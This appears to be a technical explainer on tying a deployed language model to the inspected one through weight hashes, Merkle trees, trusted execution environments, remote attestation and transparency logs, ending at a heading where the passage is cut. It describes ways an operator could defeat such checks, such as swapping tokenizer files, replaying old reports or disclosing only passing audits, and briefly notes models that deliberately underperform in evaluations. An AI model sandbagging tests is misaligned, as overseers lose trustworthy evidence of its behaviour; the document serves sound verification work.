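# Proving that a deployed AI model is the one that was inspected: weight hashes and remote attestation

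## The claim to be proved, and the hashes and secure hardware used to prove it

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it is running. Companies already use it to decide whether to send their data to a rented cloud machine. Combined with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that identifies its contents, it could also show whether the AI model answering people over the internet is the one that somebody inspected beforehand.

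Suppose a public institute, the inspector, examines a language model whose files take up 140 gigabytes (GB) and approves it. A company in another country, the operator, runs the model in its own data centre and sells access. A user sends a question, gets an answer, and would like to know that the answer came from the approved model. The user has nothing to go on but the text and the name printed above it. (Behind all this stands the developer, who trained the model and may or may not be the same company as the operator.)

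A model's name is poor evidence that the deployed model is the one that was inspected. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter its users, then withdrew the change within four days, all under the same model name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts the episode and measures how consistently a name refers to the same configuration. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces returned a label with each response, which the company documented as identifying the configuration behind it. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these labels for each of six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. The most consistent name, a dated version that OpenAI describes as fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the least consistent returned 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what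 goes into the label, so a new one may reflect only new serving software or a different processor rather than a new model. Either way, nobody can use these labels to tie an inspector's findings to the deployed model.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses *temporal validity* to mean the period during which an audit's result still describes whatever is served under the audited name. The provider can end that period at any time by changing what it serves, without telling anyone.

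### Five statements

Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim about a hosted model into two assertions: that somebody evaluated some configuration and found the property in it, and that the service people now use is that configuration. The evaluation can be flawless while the link to the service is missing. For the 140 GB model, making the link takes five statements:

1. This hash names the snapshot, meaning the exact set of model files that the inspector had, fixed at one moment.
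2. The inspection was of that hash, and not of some other files.
3. This server loaded the files with that hash.
4. This answer came from that server.
5. The model ran under the conditions that the inspector examined.

Any one of them can fail while the other four hold. The developer may hash the weights but leave out a file that changes how the model reads text. It may let the inspector test one model through a hosted connection, then hand over the hash of a different one. The operator may load a compressed copy because it is cheaper to run, or run the inspected model on one server for people who ask for proof and send ordinary questions to a different model. Or it may load the right files but begin every prompt with an instruction the inspector never saw.

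All five together do not make the model safe, since the inspector may have been wrong about it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes the same distinction for a funding agency that scores applications with a language model. Attestation can give a rejected applicant evidence that the declared model and scoring rules processed the application as submitted, but determining whether the score was fair requires bias analyses and human reviewers.

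### Weights, hashes and commitments

A language model consists of a small program and a very large table of numbers, called weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Someone who retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests changes the values of the weights but can leave the number of weights, the file sizes and the file names the same, so checking these will not reveal the substitution.

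A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length. The common choice, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same files always give the same value, and flipping one bit in 140 GB of model weights gives a value with no visible relation to the old one. For files this large, engineers often hash blocks separately and combine the results in a Merkle tree, whose top value is called the root hash. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are vastly more possible files than 256-bit values, so the security of the hash depends on nobody being able to find them.

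How hard the search is depends on who is cheating. An operator who wants to replace files that the inspector has already hashed needs a *second preimage*, meaning different files with the same hash. A developer who plans the fraud from the start has more freedom, because it can prepare a harmless model for the inspector and another for deployment, and adjust both until their hashes match. Such a pair is a *collision*, and a hash function has *collision resistance* if finding any collision is computationally infeasible.

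NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, puts the strength of SHA-256 against collisions at 128 bits, which means roughly $2^{128}$ attempts. Against second preimages the strength falls slightly as the data get longer:

$$256 - \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{length in bits}}{512}\right)$$

For 140 GB hashed in one piece this comes to about 225 bits. Both figures are far beyond the reach of any computer, unless someone finds a shortcut. Cryptographers look for shortcuts by attacking cut-down versions of the function. The full SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents practical collisions at 35 steps, up from 31, and theoretical ones at up to 37. That leaves a decent margin, but attacks can improve until no margin is left. NIST deprecated an older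 function, SHA-1, in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, partly because of a collision attack.

Matching hashes show only that two sets of files are identical. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, draws on a point that Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004, that a program's hash identifies it but does not guarantee anything about what it does. A mismatch also reveals little about behaviour, because changing one weight by the smallest possible amount produces a completely different hash but no difference that a user would notice in the model's answers.

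Once the developer publishes the hash, it works as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. The developer can keep the weights secret but can't later pass off other files as the ones it hashed. Imamura notes that the data stays secret only if it is too unpredictable for anyone to find by hashing guesses. Seventy billion trained weights easily meet this condition, but a one-line system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) might not. The usual remedy is to hash the prompt together with a long random number that the publisher keeps private. Commitments can also cover a user's inputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which protected hardware signs a hash of each private input, which fixes what the model received without revealing it.

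### From a protected program to a signed report

The hash alone does not prove which model a distant server is running, because the operator can copy the right 64 characters from the inspector's website and display them beside any model. Something inside the operator's data centre has to compute the hash of the running model and report it accurately, even though the operator owns the machine.

The secure hardware would be a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. A server for a large model would typically use a *confidential virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer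 with its own operating system inside a TEE, and graphics processors with matching protections.

The user cannot see this isolation. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the director of an industry consortium, explains that a customer who does not trust the host to leave a program alone has no reason to trust the host's word that the program is in a TEE. The evidence therefore has to come from the chip.

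It starts with a *measurement*, a hash of what the TEE loads. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the initial contents of its memory; call the result $m$. The 140 GB of weights are normally not there yet, because they arrive from disk later. Software that $m$ already covers must therefore hash the weight files itself and add the result to an append-only register. Adding a value $h$ replaces the register's content $r$ with

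$$r' = H(r \,\|\, h),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean joining the two values end to end. Since nobody can work out an addition that leads back to an earlier value, software that misbehaves later cannot erase an entry. On request, the processor signs the lot. In simplified form, the *attestation report* on a processor with Intel's TDX design is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, r, d).$$

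Here $k$ is a signing key that belongs to the hardware. The program inside can fill the field $d$, for instance with a random number (a *nonce*) that the checker has just sent.

According to Bicakci, the checker must confirm that the signature leads back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, that the measurements match the expected values, and that the nonce is the new one. Without the nonce check, the operator could replay an old report from when the server's measurements did match.

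The chip signs $m$, which identifies the program that hashed the weights, so its signature supports the weight hash only indirectly. A program written to record the approved hash whatever weights it loads would also get a valid signature, but with a different $m$. The user therefore has to know which program $m$ identifies. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the identical program from it, the user can find out with some work. Imamura points out that if the program is closed, a checker can confirm that *something* with that measurement is running but must trust whoever supplied the number for the rest. The evidence also covers only the moment when the weights were hashed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes them once at startup and reuses the result for every answer, as any practical system would, so the protected software has to ensure that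 nothing swaps the weights afterwards.

Signatures rest on different mathematics from hashes, and recent reports have cast doubt on their security. Intel and AMD processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, and an attacker who could forge the chip's signature could falsely attest to any weights, however strong the hash. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that AI models have found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. In a joint statement quoted in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge weaknesses in some internet cryptography, but say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. If the weakness becomes practical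 to exploit, manufacturers will have to move attestation to post-quantum signatures, and a software update may not be enough where they fixed the keys in the silicon at the factory.

### Who holds which role

The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet protocols, published in 2023 as RFC 9334. It defines roles by what each one produces and consumes, and leaves open who fills them. The inspected model would fill them like this:

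| Role | Task | Party in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The operator's server: the chip and the software it has measured |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce genuine evidence | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to expect in an honest report | The inspector, for the weights; whoever publishes the serving software, for the rest |
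| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values | The user's own software, or a checking service that the user trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verdict | The user |

The right-hand column deliberately omits the operator, although the operator owns the attester, but this separation is fragile. RFC 9334 describes a "passport" arrangement, in which the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to everyone who connects. In the "background-check" arrangement, the user receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport arrangement is simpler for the user, who needs to understand only one kind of document and trust one signer. But if the operator also runs the verifier, the user is back to taking the operator's word. The safest variant runs the verifier and the relying party on the same machine, which RFC 9334 allows.

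Reference values raise a similar worry because they typically come from a manufacturer or software vendor, which for a model would naturally be the developer. Imamura's design treats the developer as someone who may supply forged or outdated values. Having the inspector publish the weight hash prevents this for the weights, but the problem remains unresolved for the serving software.

RFC 9334 also does not specify which facts the evidence should contain, so it has no entry for a model's weights. The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual draft from February 2026 and not a standard, proposes entries for the integrity of model parameters, among other things.

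### Integrity against the machine's owner

Commercial confidential computing is mostly about secrecy. In one example from RFC 9334, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside its devices and does not want customers to see it. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device attests to the server. The relying party in that example is the manufacturer, which is protecting something it owns. The user of an inspected model, by contrast, is receiving an answer and wants to know where it came from. This user needs proof of *integrity*, meaning that the right weights, unaltered, produced the answer. The user needs that proof just as much when the weights are public, even though the server may then have hardly anything to hide except its signing keys.

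Who counts as an attacker depends on the aim. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system that keeps prompts and responses confidential when a language model runs in the cloud. It assumes that the provider follows the protocol, because the provider's income and reputation depend on doing so, and it explicitly excludes a malicious provider that bypasses the attested software. That assumption is sensible for a customer worried about snooping, but a proof that the deployed model is the inspected one can't rely on it, because the operator is the party under suspicion. The operator also has a financial incentive to substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed model, which would save money on every answer.

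Ownership of the machine also matters. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. An organisation checking its own computers can endorse only those. The inspector and the user cannot do this, because every relevant machine is in the operator's building.

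Assessments of whether the hardware is ready depend on the adversary considered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes nearly this scheme, in which a TEE hashes the weights and code at evaluation and again at deployment, and rates it feasible within one to four years. It calls the technology very close to production-ready but leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or new ones are needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers building on today's commercial TEEs a near-term prospect. It says that attestation able to withstand a state with physical access to the machines still requires research, and that the gap between the two is "substantial but is narrowing".

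## Recording the inspected model as a hash

The inspector of the 140 GB model receives a folder. Most of it is weights, which developers usually split into large files called shards. The rest is a handful of small files that the serving software needs in order to use the weights. A hash protects only the data that go into it, so somebody has to decide which files count as the model. The whole procedure has four steps:

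1. Fix one version of the folder and list every file that can affect the model's answers.
2. Put the list into a canonical form (one agreed order, one way of writing file names, one text format), so that everyone who starts from the same files gets the same bytes.
3. Hash the files, then hash the resulting hashes, until a single value is left.
4. Publish that value, along with whatever another person needs to compute it again.

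### Which files to hash

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, counts weights, configuration files, tokenizers and training logs among the parts of a model. It recommends one *manifest* for the whole collection, meaning a list with a hash for each file, because separate records for separate files can drift apart. For an inspected model, the useful test is whether a file can change an answer. Training logs cannot, but all of these can:

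| File | What it fixes | What an operator could change if the hash left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | The trained numbers | The model itself |
| Architecture file | The number and size of the layers, and how the model keeps track of word positions | How the program combines the weights, and how much text the model can handle |
| Tokenizer | Which number stands for which piece of text | What the model reads, and what its output spells |
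| Chat template | How the software lays out a conversation for the model | Text inserted around every message |
| Default generation settings | How the software picks each word unless told otherwise | How random the answers are |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights applied on top of the main ones | Anything that later training added, including refusals |

If the inspector hashes only the weight shards, an operator could swap the tokenizer's entries for "yes" and "no". The approved model would then print the opposite answer, and the hash of its weights would still match. Adapters are easy to leave out of the hash because they are often downloaded separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* computes its model hash over both the base weights and a "robust adapter". A hash of the base weights alone would still match if the server ran without the adapter.

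An operator can add files as well as change them. Some serving software loads an adapter or program code just because it is in the folder. CoSAI suggests that sites distributing models could reject components that are missing from the manifest, and a server needs the same rule.

Weight files can also contain program code. Files in pickle, an older Python format, can run code when software opens them. Meta runs language models for WhatsApp inside TEEs, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that the system's servers stored and loaded models as pickle files. The hash of a pickle file covers the code as well as the weights, but an inspector who only tested the model's answers has not examined that code.

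Hashing every file also has a drawback, because correcting a typo in a README would change the model's hash. Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), skips the bookkeeping files of the version-control system git by default, and an inspector could leave out documentation for the same reason.

The canonical form has to preserve file names and boundaries. If a tool simply joins the files end to end and hashes the result, someone can rename a file, or move bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next, without changing the hash. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's digests of private files did not preserve the file structure, which Meta has since fixed. A manifest avoids the problem by pairing each path $p_i$ with the hash of the file $f_i$ found there:

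$$\text{root} = H\big(\mathrm{canon}\big[(p_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big]\big), \qquad p_1 < p_2 < \cdots < p_n.$$

### From 140 GB to 32 bytes

A manifest works well for someone who can read each file in full before using it. A server that loads weights from an untrusted disk must check small pieces as it reads them, which requires a Merkle tree.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, builds its trees with dm-verity, a component of the Linux operating system. Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes the layout. The software cuts the data into blocks, here of 4,096 bytes, and computes a SHA-256 hash of each. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a block of the same size. The software then hashes those blocks of hashes, packs the results into further blocks, and repeats this until one block remains. For 140 GB the count is:

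| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 | 70 KB |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 | 4 KB |

The root hash is the 32-byte hash of the single block at level 4. The four levels of hashes add 1.1 GB, or about 0.8% of the model's size. That share hardly depends on model size, because each level is 128 times smaller than the one below it, and $\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{127}$. Tinfoil measured 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

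To verify one block of weights, the server reads that block and one block of hashes from each of the four levels, 20 KB in all. It hashes the block of weights and compares the result with the corresponding entry in level 1. It then hashes the level 1 block, compares the result with the corresponding entry in level 2, and continues up to the root hash. An attacker who alters a weight can also alter the level 1 entry to match, but then the level 1 block no longer matches its entry in level 2, and so on up to the root hash, which the attacker cannot change because the inspector has published it.

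A tree that joins hashes in pairs would need only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, to verify the same block. But it would have 26 levels, and disks deliver data in whole blocks anyway, so the wide tree needs fewer reads.

Recomputing the root hash from the files also requires the hash algorithm, the block size, the number of blocks, and the *salt*, a string that dm-verity adds to every block before hashing. The inspector should publish these with the root hash. Building the tree is quick. Tinfoil packaged a 183 GB model in just over four minutes, which suggests about three minutes for 140 GB.

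### Harmless changes that alter the hash

Suppose the operator receives the approved model in 30 shards and repacks it into 15 because its software loads them faster that way. Every weight is the same, but the file hashes and the root hash are all different. Converting the weights from pickle to safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, has the same effect. So does rewriting 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, which can preserve every value exactly while doubling the size of the files. (Going the other way, to fewer bits, usually changes the values too, and then the inspector's findings may no longer hold.)

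One remedy is to hash the weights themselves rather than the files that store them. *TAO* (2025), a system for settling disputes about neural-network computations, sorts the weights' *tensors* (named tables of numbers) by name and hashes each one's raw bytes together with its number type, shape and memory layout. Moving a tensor to another shard does not change its hash, and neither should switching to a new file format that keeps the names and layout. Changing the number type still changes the hash. *TAO* also builds a second tree over the model's sequence of operations, which fixes the architecture.

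Common tools do not yet support this approach. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's signing tool can hash files and parts of files but not tensors. dm-verity cannot use a tensor hash either, because it works only with numbered blocks on a disk. An inspector could publish both a tensor hash, for recognising the same weights in different packaging, and a dm-verity root hash, for a server to enforce.

The other remedy is to make the packaging *deterministic*, so that the same input yields the same bytes. Tinfoil packs a model's files into a read-only disk image before building the tree, and the image's bytes can depend on the version of the program that wrote it. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the root hash depends only on a specific revision of the model on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models) and a numbered "pack schema" that freezes the file layout and the tools. Tinfoil's *modelwrap*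 (2026), the program that does the packing, runs inside a fixed software image with exact tool versions and sets the hash algorithm and block sizes explicitly in case a tool's defaults change. Anyone can run it on the same revision and compare the root hash.

Deterministic packaging only guarantees that people who start from the same revision get the same hash. It does not make a re-sharded copy match the original. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* also derives the salt from the model's name and revision, so identical files uploaded under another name produce a different root hash. A mismatch alone is therefore not enough to accuse the operator of fraud. The quickest check is to repackage the operator's copy using the inspector's procedure.

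### Hashes and signatures

A hash identifies a set of bytes but not who chose them. Someone who breaks into the inspector's website could replace the approved hash with another, and visitors could not tell. If the inspector digitally signs the hash, visitors can check that it came from the inspector.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation. A separate file lists every file of the model with its hash, and one signature covers the entire list. To verify a model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with such a signature since March 2025.

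The format accepts ordinary long-lived keys, but these can leak, and whoever holds a leaked key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers an alternative, described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, where the company can spot a rogue insider signing in its name.

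A valid signature from the developer does not show that anybody inspected the model. The developer can sign the inspected version and later sign a different one, and both signatures will verify. To accept only the inspected version, the user's software needs that version's root hash as well as the signature.

The inspector's signature is more useful here than the developer's. CoSAI's scheme lets a named party make claims of the form "model X has property P", and others can add claims after the developer has signed the model. The user still has to decide whether to trust the inspector, but knows who made the claim and which bytes it covers.

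### Weights that outsiders cannot see

The inspector's hash needs little trust when the weights are open, because anyone can download the files and recompute it. If the weights are closed, outsiders can only compare one hash with another. Tinfoil packages private models in the same way and notes that users can verify they get the same model every time without seeing the weights. This check would detect the silent changes that Ristea and Mavroudis could not interpret. But outsiders cannot tell whether the hash belongs to the model the inspector tested, so the inspector has to compute it from the files it examined rather than copy it from the developer.

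Cryptographers define a commitment more strictly than "a published hash". *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) takes the example of an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit and whose customers want to know that it has not switched to another. The company publishes

$$com = \mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho),$$

where $m$ is the model and $\rho$ is a random value, like the one that protects a short system prompt from guessing. The scheme must be *binding* and *hiding*, the formal names for fixing the model and revealing nothing about it. Even for 140 GB of weights, a plain hash is not fully hiding, because anyone who obtains a leaked copy can hash it and confirm that it is genuine. Mixing in $\rho$ prevents this, but the company then has to give $\rho$ to the inspector as well.

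Publishing the whole manifest reveals more than publishing only the root hash. If a secret model uses an open model's tokenizer unchanged, anyone can identify the tokenizer from its hash. A developer who wants to keep such details secret would therefore publish only the root hash.

The developer can later *open* the commitment by revealing the committed information to someone entitled to see it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a regulator who receives this information and checks it against the public value. In other designs, the developer never opens the commitment. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing hosted models, the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model at deployment and keeps the model confidential. The hash binds the provider to a model it chose itself, which nobody else has necessarily inspected.

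Meta already publishes commitments to undisclosed models. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* lists the five kinds of item that Meta records in a public log for its WhatsApp system. Three are "auditable", including the programs that the servers run, while models and system prompts are "private".

### A public log of hashes

A commitment holds a developer to one model only if everyone sees the same commitment. A dishonest developer could give the inspector one hash and set some users' software to check for another, and neither the inspector nor the users would notice unless they compared hashes.

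A *transparency log* saves users from making the comparison themselves. It is a public list that anyone can read, and entries can be added but not changed or removed. Users accept a model's hash only if it appears in the log. The developer can still add a second hash for the uninspected model, but the inspector can then find it and announce that it never examined that version. Apple applies such a rule to the software that runs AI requests in its data centres. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log.

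Users do not have to download the log to check it, because the log is itself a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, which specifies the logs for website certificates and notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data, work through a tree with seven entries. Suppose the fourth entry is the inspected model's hash, and hashing that entry gives $d$. The log sends three values, $c$, $g$ and $l$, and the user's software computes

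$$h = H(c \,\|\, d), \qquad k = H(g \,\|\, h), \qquad \text{root} = H(k \,\|\, l).$$

(The full version puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) If the result equals the log's signed root, the entry is in the log. For a log with a million entries, this *inclusion proof* takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A *consistency proof* of similar length shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's, so the operator cannot delete or rewrite an old entry without being detected.

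The log is useful only if somebody checks it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitoring program that alerts software publishers to unexpected signatures in their name. An inspector would need something similar for each model it has approved. The names in the log also have to be reliable, or the inspector may watch one name while users' software accepts an entry under another. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's system did not enforce its naming scheme, and they rated the flaw high severity. Meta fixed it before launch, along with the flaw in the private digests.

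The log's operator could still show one version of the log to the inspector and another to certain users. Each version would be internally consistent, and every proof would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party.

Independent *witnesses* can reduce the need for that trust. A witness stores the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs only if the proof is correct. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users' software can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before it accepts an inclusion proof, so an operator would have to corrupt or deceive enough of them to show two versions of the log. Sigstore announced a new version of its log in *Rekor v2 GA* and promised to build in witnessing "soon". Meta's log, which the internet company Cloudflare runs, relied on a single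 honest party when Hess and colleagues reviewed it.

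## Tying the inspection's findings to that hash, and to quantised or fine-tuned copies

The inspector can identify the 140 GB model by a root hash and record that hash in a public log. But a user who looks up the entry can't tell from it how the model behaves or whether anyone tested those files.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble criticised a plan for personal computers in which a security chip would sign hashes of the start-up code and the operating system. They argued that anyone checking those hashes, such as a seller of digital content, would want to know how the machine would behave, for example whether it kept programs strictly apart, and not its exact configuration. To work out that behaviour from a hash, the checker would have to analyse every operating system at every patch level. Sadeghi and Stüble expected checkers to accept only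 a few mainstream configurations instead. Every security patch would also change the hash, even if the relevant behaviour stayed the same.

One proposal is for machines to attest to their properties rather than their exact configurations, with trusted third parties certifying which configurations have which properties. An AI model's inspector is such a third party. If the inspector holds the files and users trust it, it can sign the root hash and its findings together.

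This isn't enough if the developer refuses to give the inspector the weights to hash, or if users doubt that the inspector ran the tests it reports or ran them on those files. Imamura notes that a certificate of the older kind proves only that the third party signed it, not that any inspection took place. Running the inspection inside a TEE helps with both problems.

### Running the inspection inside a TEE

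The forerunner is a system that Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built on Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The protected program reads in a model $M$ and a test set $D$, hashes both as it reads them, runs the test and obtains an accuracy $a$. The hardware then signs the three together:

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, H(D),\, a\big).$$

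Hashing each file as it is read prevents the machine's owner from swapping it between the hash and the test. Someone outside the system must vouch for the test set, since its hash doesn't show whether the questions are any good. The checker also needs an outside list of which programs may attest to which properties. Duddu and colleagues tried the system on small classifiers, the largest 59 MB, that predicted things such as a person's income bracket from census data.

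*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, in a setting where the developer and the inspector do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the inspector wants to keep its test questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them. In each of the design's three protocols, a fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it, so both parties can check which program will decrypt their data before they send any.

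1. **Prepare** (optional). The developer sends the encrypted model $M$. The TEE quantises it, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits, and returns the smaller model $M_q$.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model, and the inspector sends a test program and test questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code from either side cannot interfere with the hashes, and publishes a single overall result $R$.
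3. **Inference.** The TEE that serves users fetches the earlier attestations from a transparency log and includes them in its own. It then loads the developer's model, and shuts down if the model's hash does not match.

| Protocol | What the attestation binds together | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of $M$ and $M_q$ | $M_q$ is a quantised form of $M$ |
| Audit | Hash of the model, hash of the test program and questions, result $R$ | This model got this result on this test |
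| Inference | Hash of the model, the prompt, the answer, result $R$ | The answer came from a model with this result |

The audit attestation is useful only if the signature covers the score $R$. Schnabl and colleagues describe it that way in their text, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes $R$ next to them. If an engineer copied the pseudocode, someone could change the score without invalidating the signature.

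For their prototype, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave (Amazon's version of a TEE) on four processor cores. To make it fit, they quantised it to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, and compared the enclave with the same number of cores without an enclave and with an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) running the model at 16 bits:

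| | Enclave | Plain processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the plain processor, without the enclave, with the GPU. An inspection that generates a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, against about 80 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from running a language model without a GPU. The enclave reduced the speed by a tenth, but doubled the price by requiring a larger machine.

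GPUs with their own TEE remove most of this penalty. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) tested an unquantised Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The full MMLU exam took 7.9 minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and attestation. The comparison run also used the TEE, so the 12 seconds exclude any overhead from the TEE itself. Their attestation covers the tokenizer as well as the weights. They assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, which was 94 GB in this case, so the 140 GB model would need several GPUs or quantisation.

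The result also has to connect to the hash that the inspector published. Two attestations form a chain only if they contain the same hash of the same object. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* shows how easily a chain breaks when two tools hash the same data differently. An audit program might record an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the weight files while the server enforces a dm-verity root hash, and nobody could tell from the two values that they belong to the same model. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this for datasets by having a TEE compute both hashes from the same data and attest to the pair. The same method should work for weights, though it is simpler if the audit program computes the inspector's root hash itself.

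None of this ensures that the test is a good one. Sadeghi and Stüble already thought it difficult, if not impossible, to determine in practice which properties a configuration has, and weights are harder to analyse than an operating system. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a TEE would still attest to the misleading score. A TEE can also attest only to tests that a program can run. If the inspector's most important finding comes from an expert who spent a week trying to get round the model's refusals, users still have to trust the inspector.

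### Showing only the good results

In the design that Imamura published in October 2026 under the similar name *Attestable Audit*, the developer has the audit run and passes the certificate on. Imamura wrote it mainly for closed-source programs, but it also covers weights. Simplified for weights, the TEE signs a hash of

$$d = \big(H(S),\; H(\mathit{Aux}),\; \mathit{Conf},\; \mathit{Verdict}\big),$$

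where $S$ is the secret weights, $\mathit{Aux}$ is any other secret input, $\mathit{Conf}$ is the configuration of the audit and $\mathit{Verdict}$ is its outcome. The configuration, the verdict and the audit program are all public, so anyone can check what the TEE ran. One of Imamura's examples is a score for how well a model resists prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads. The working prototype is much more modest: it checks Python scripts with a standard security scanner.

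A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, a weakness Imamura calls selective disclosure. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test one time in twenty. A developer who runs the test twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one pass, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The certificate from a passing run is genuine and proves that this audit, in this configuration, gave this verdict, but it does not rule out that the other nineteen runs failed.

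Imamura proposes that users, or whoever sets their policy, state in advance which audit configurations they require. That stops a developer from choosing an easy test. If the configuration also fixes the random seeds, repeating the test on the same weights should give much the same result. But a developer could still make many slightly different versions of the model and submit them until one passes.

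Schnabl and colleagues' design makes selective disclosure harder, although they do not present it as a solution to that problem. The inspector has to encrypt the questions for each new TEE, so it knows how many times the developer has attempted the test and can publish the number. However, outsiders cannot see the questions to judge whether the test was any good. Imamura's configuration is public, so outsiders can see it, but the developer can also train on whatever it contains.

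An audit certificate needs no nonce, because a result from last year remains a true record of last year's test. But the certificate can become invalid if someone finds a flaw in the TEE that ran the audit. The manufacturer may then revoke that version of the hardware's software, and every certificate issued under it stops verifying. Someone has to rerun the whole audit on a repaired machine, so an inspector that relies on such certificates should keep its test data and make sure that the developer keeps the weights.

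### Proving that one model is the quantised form of another

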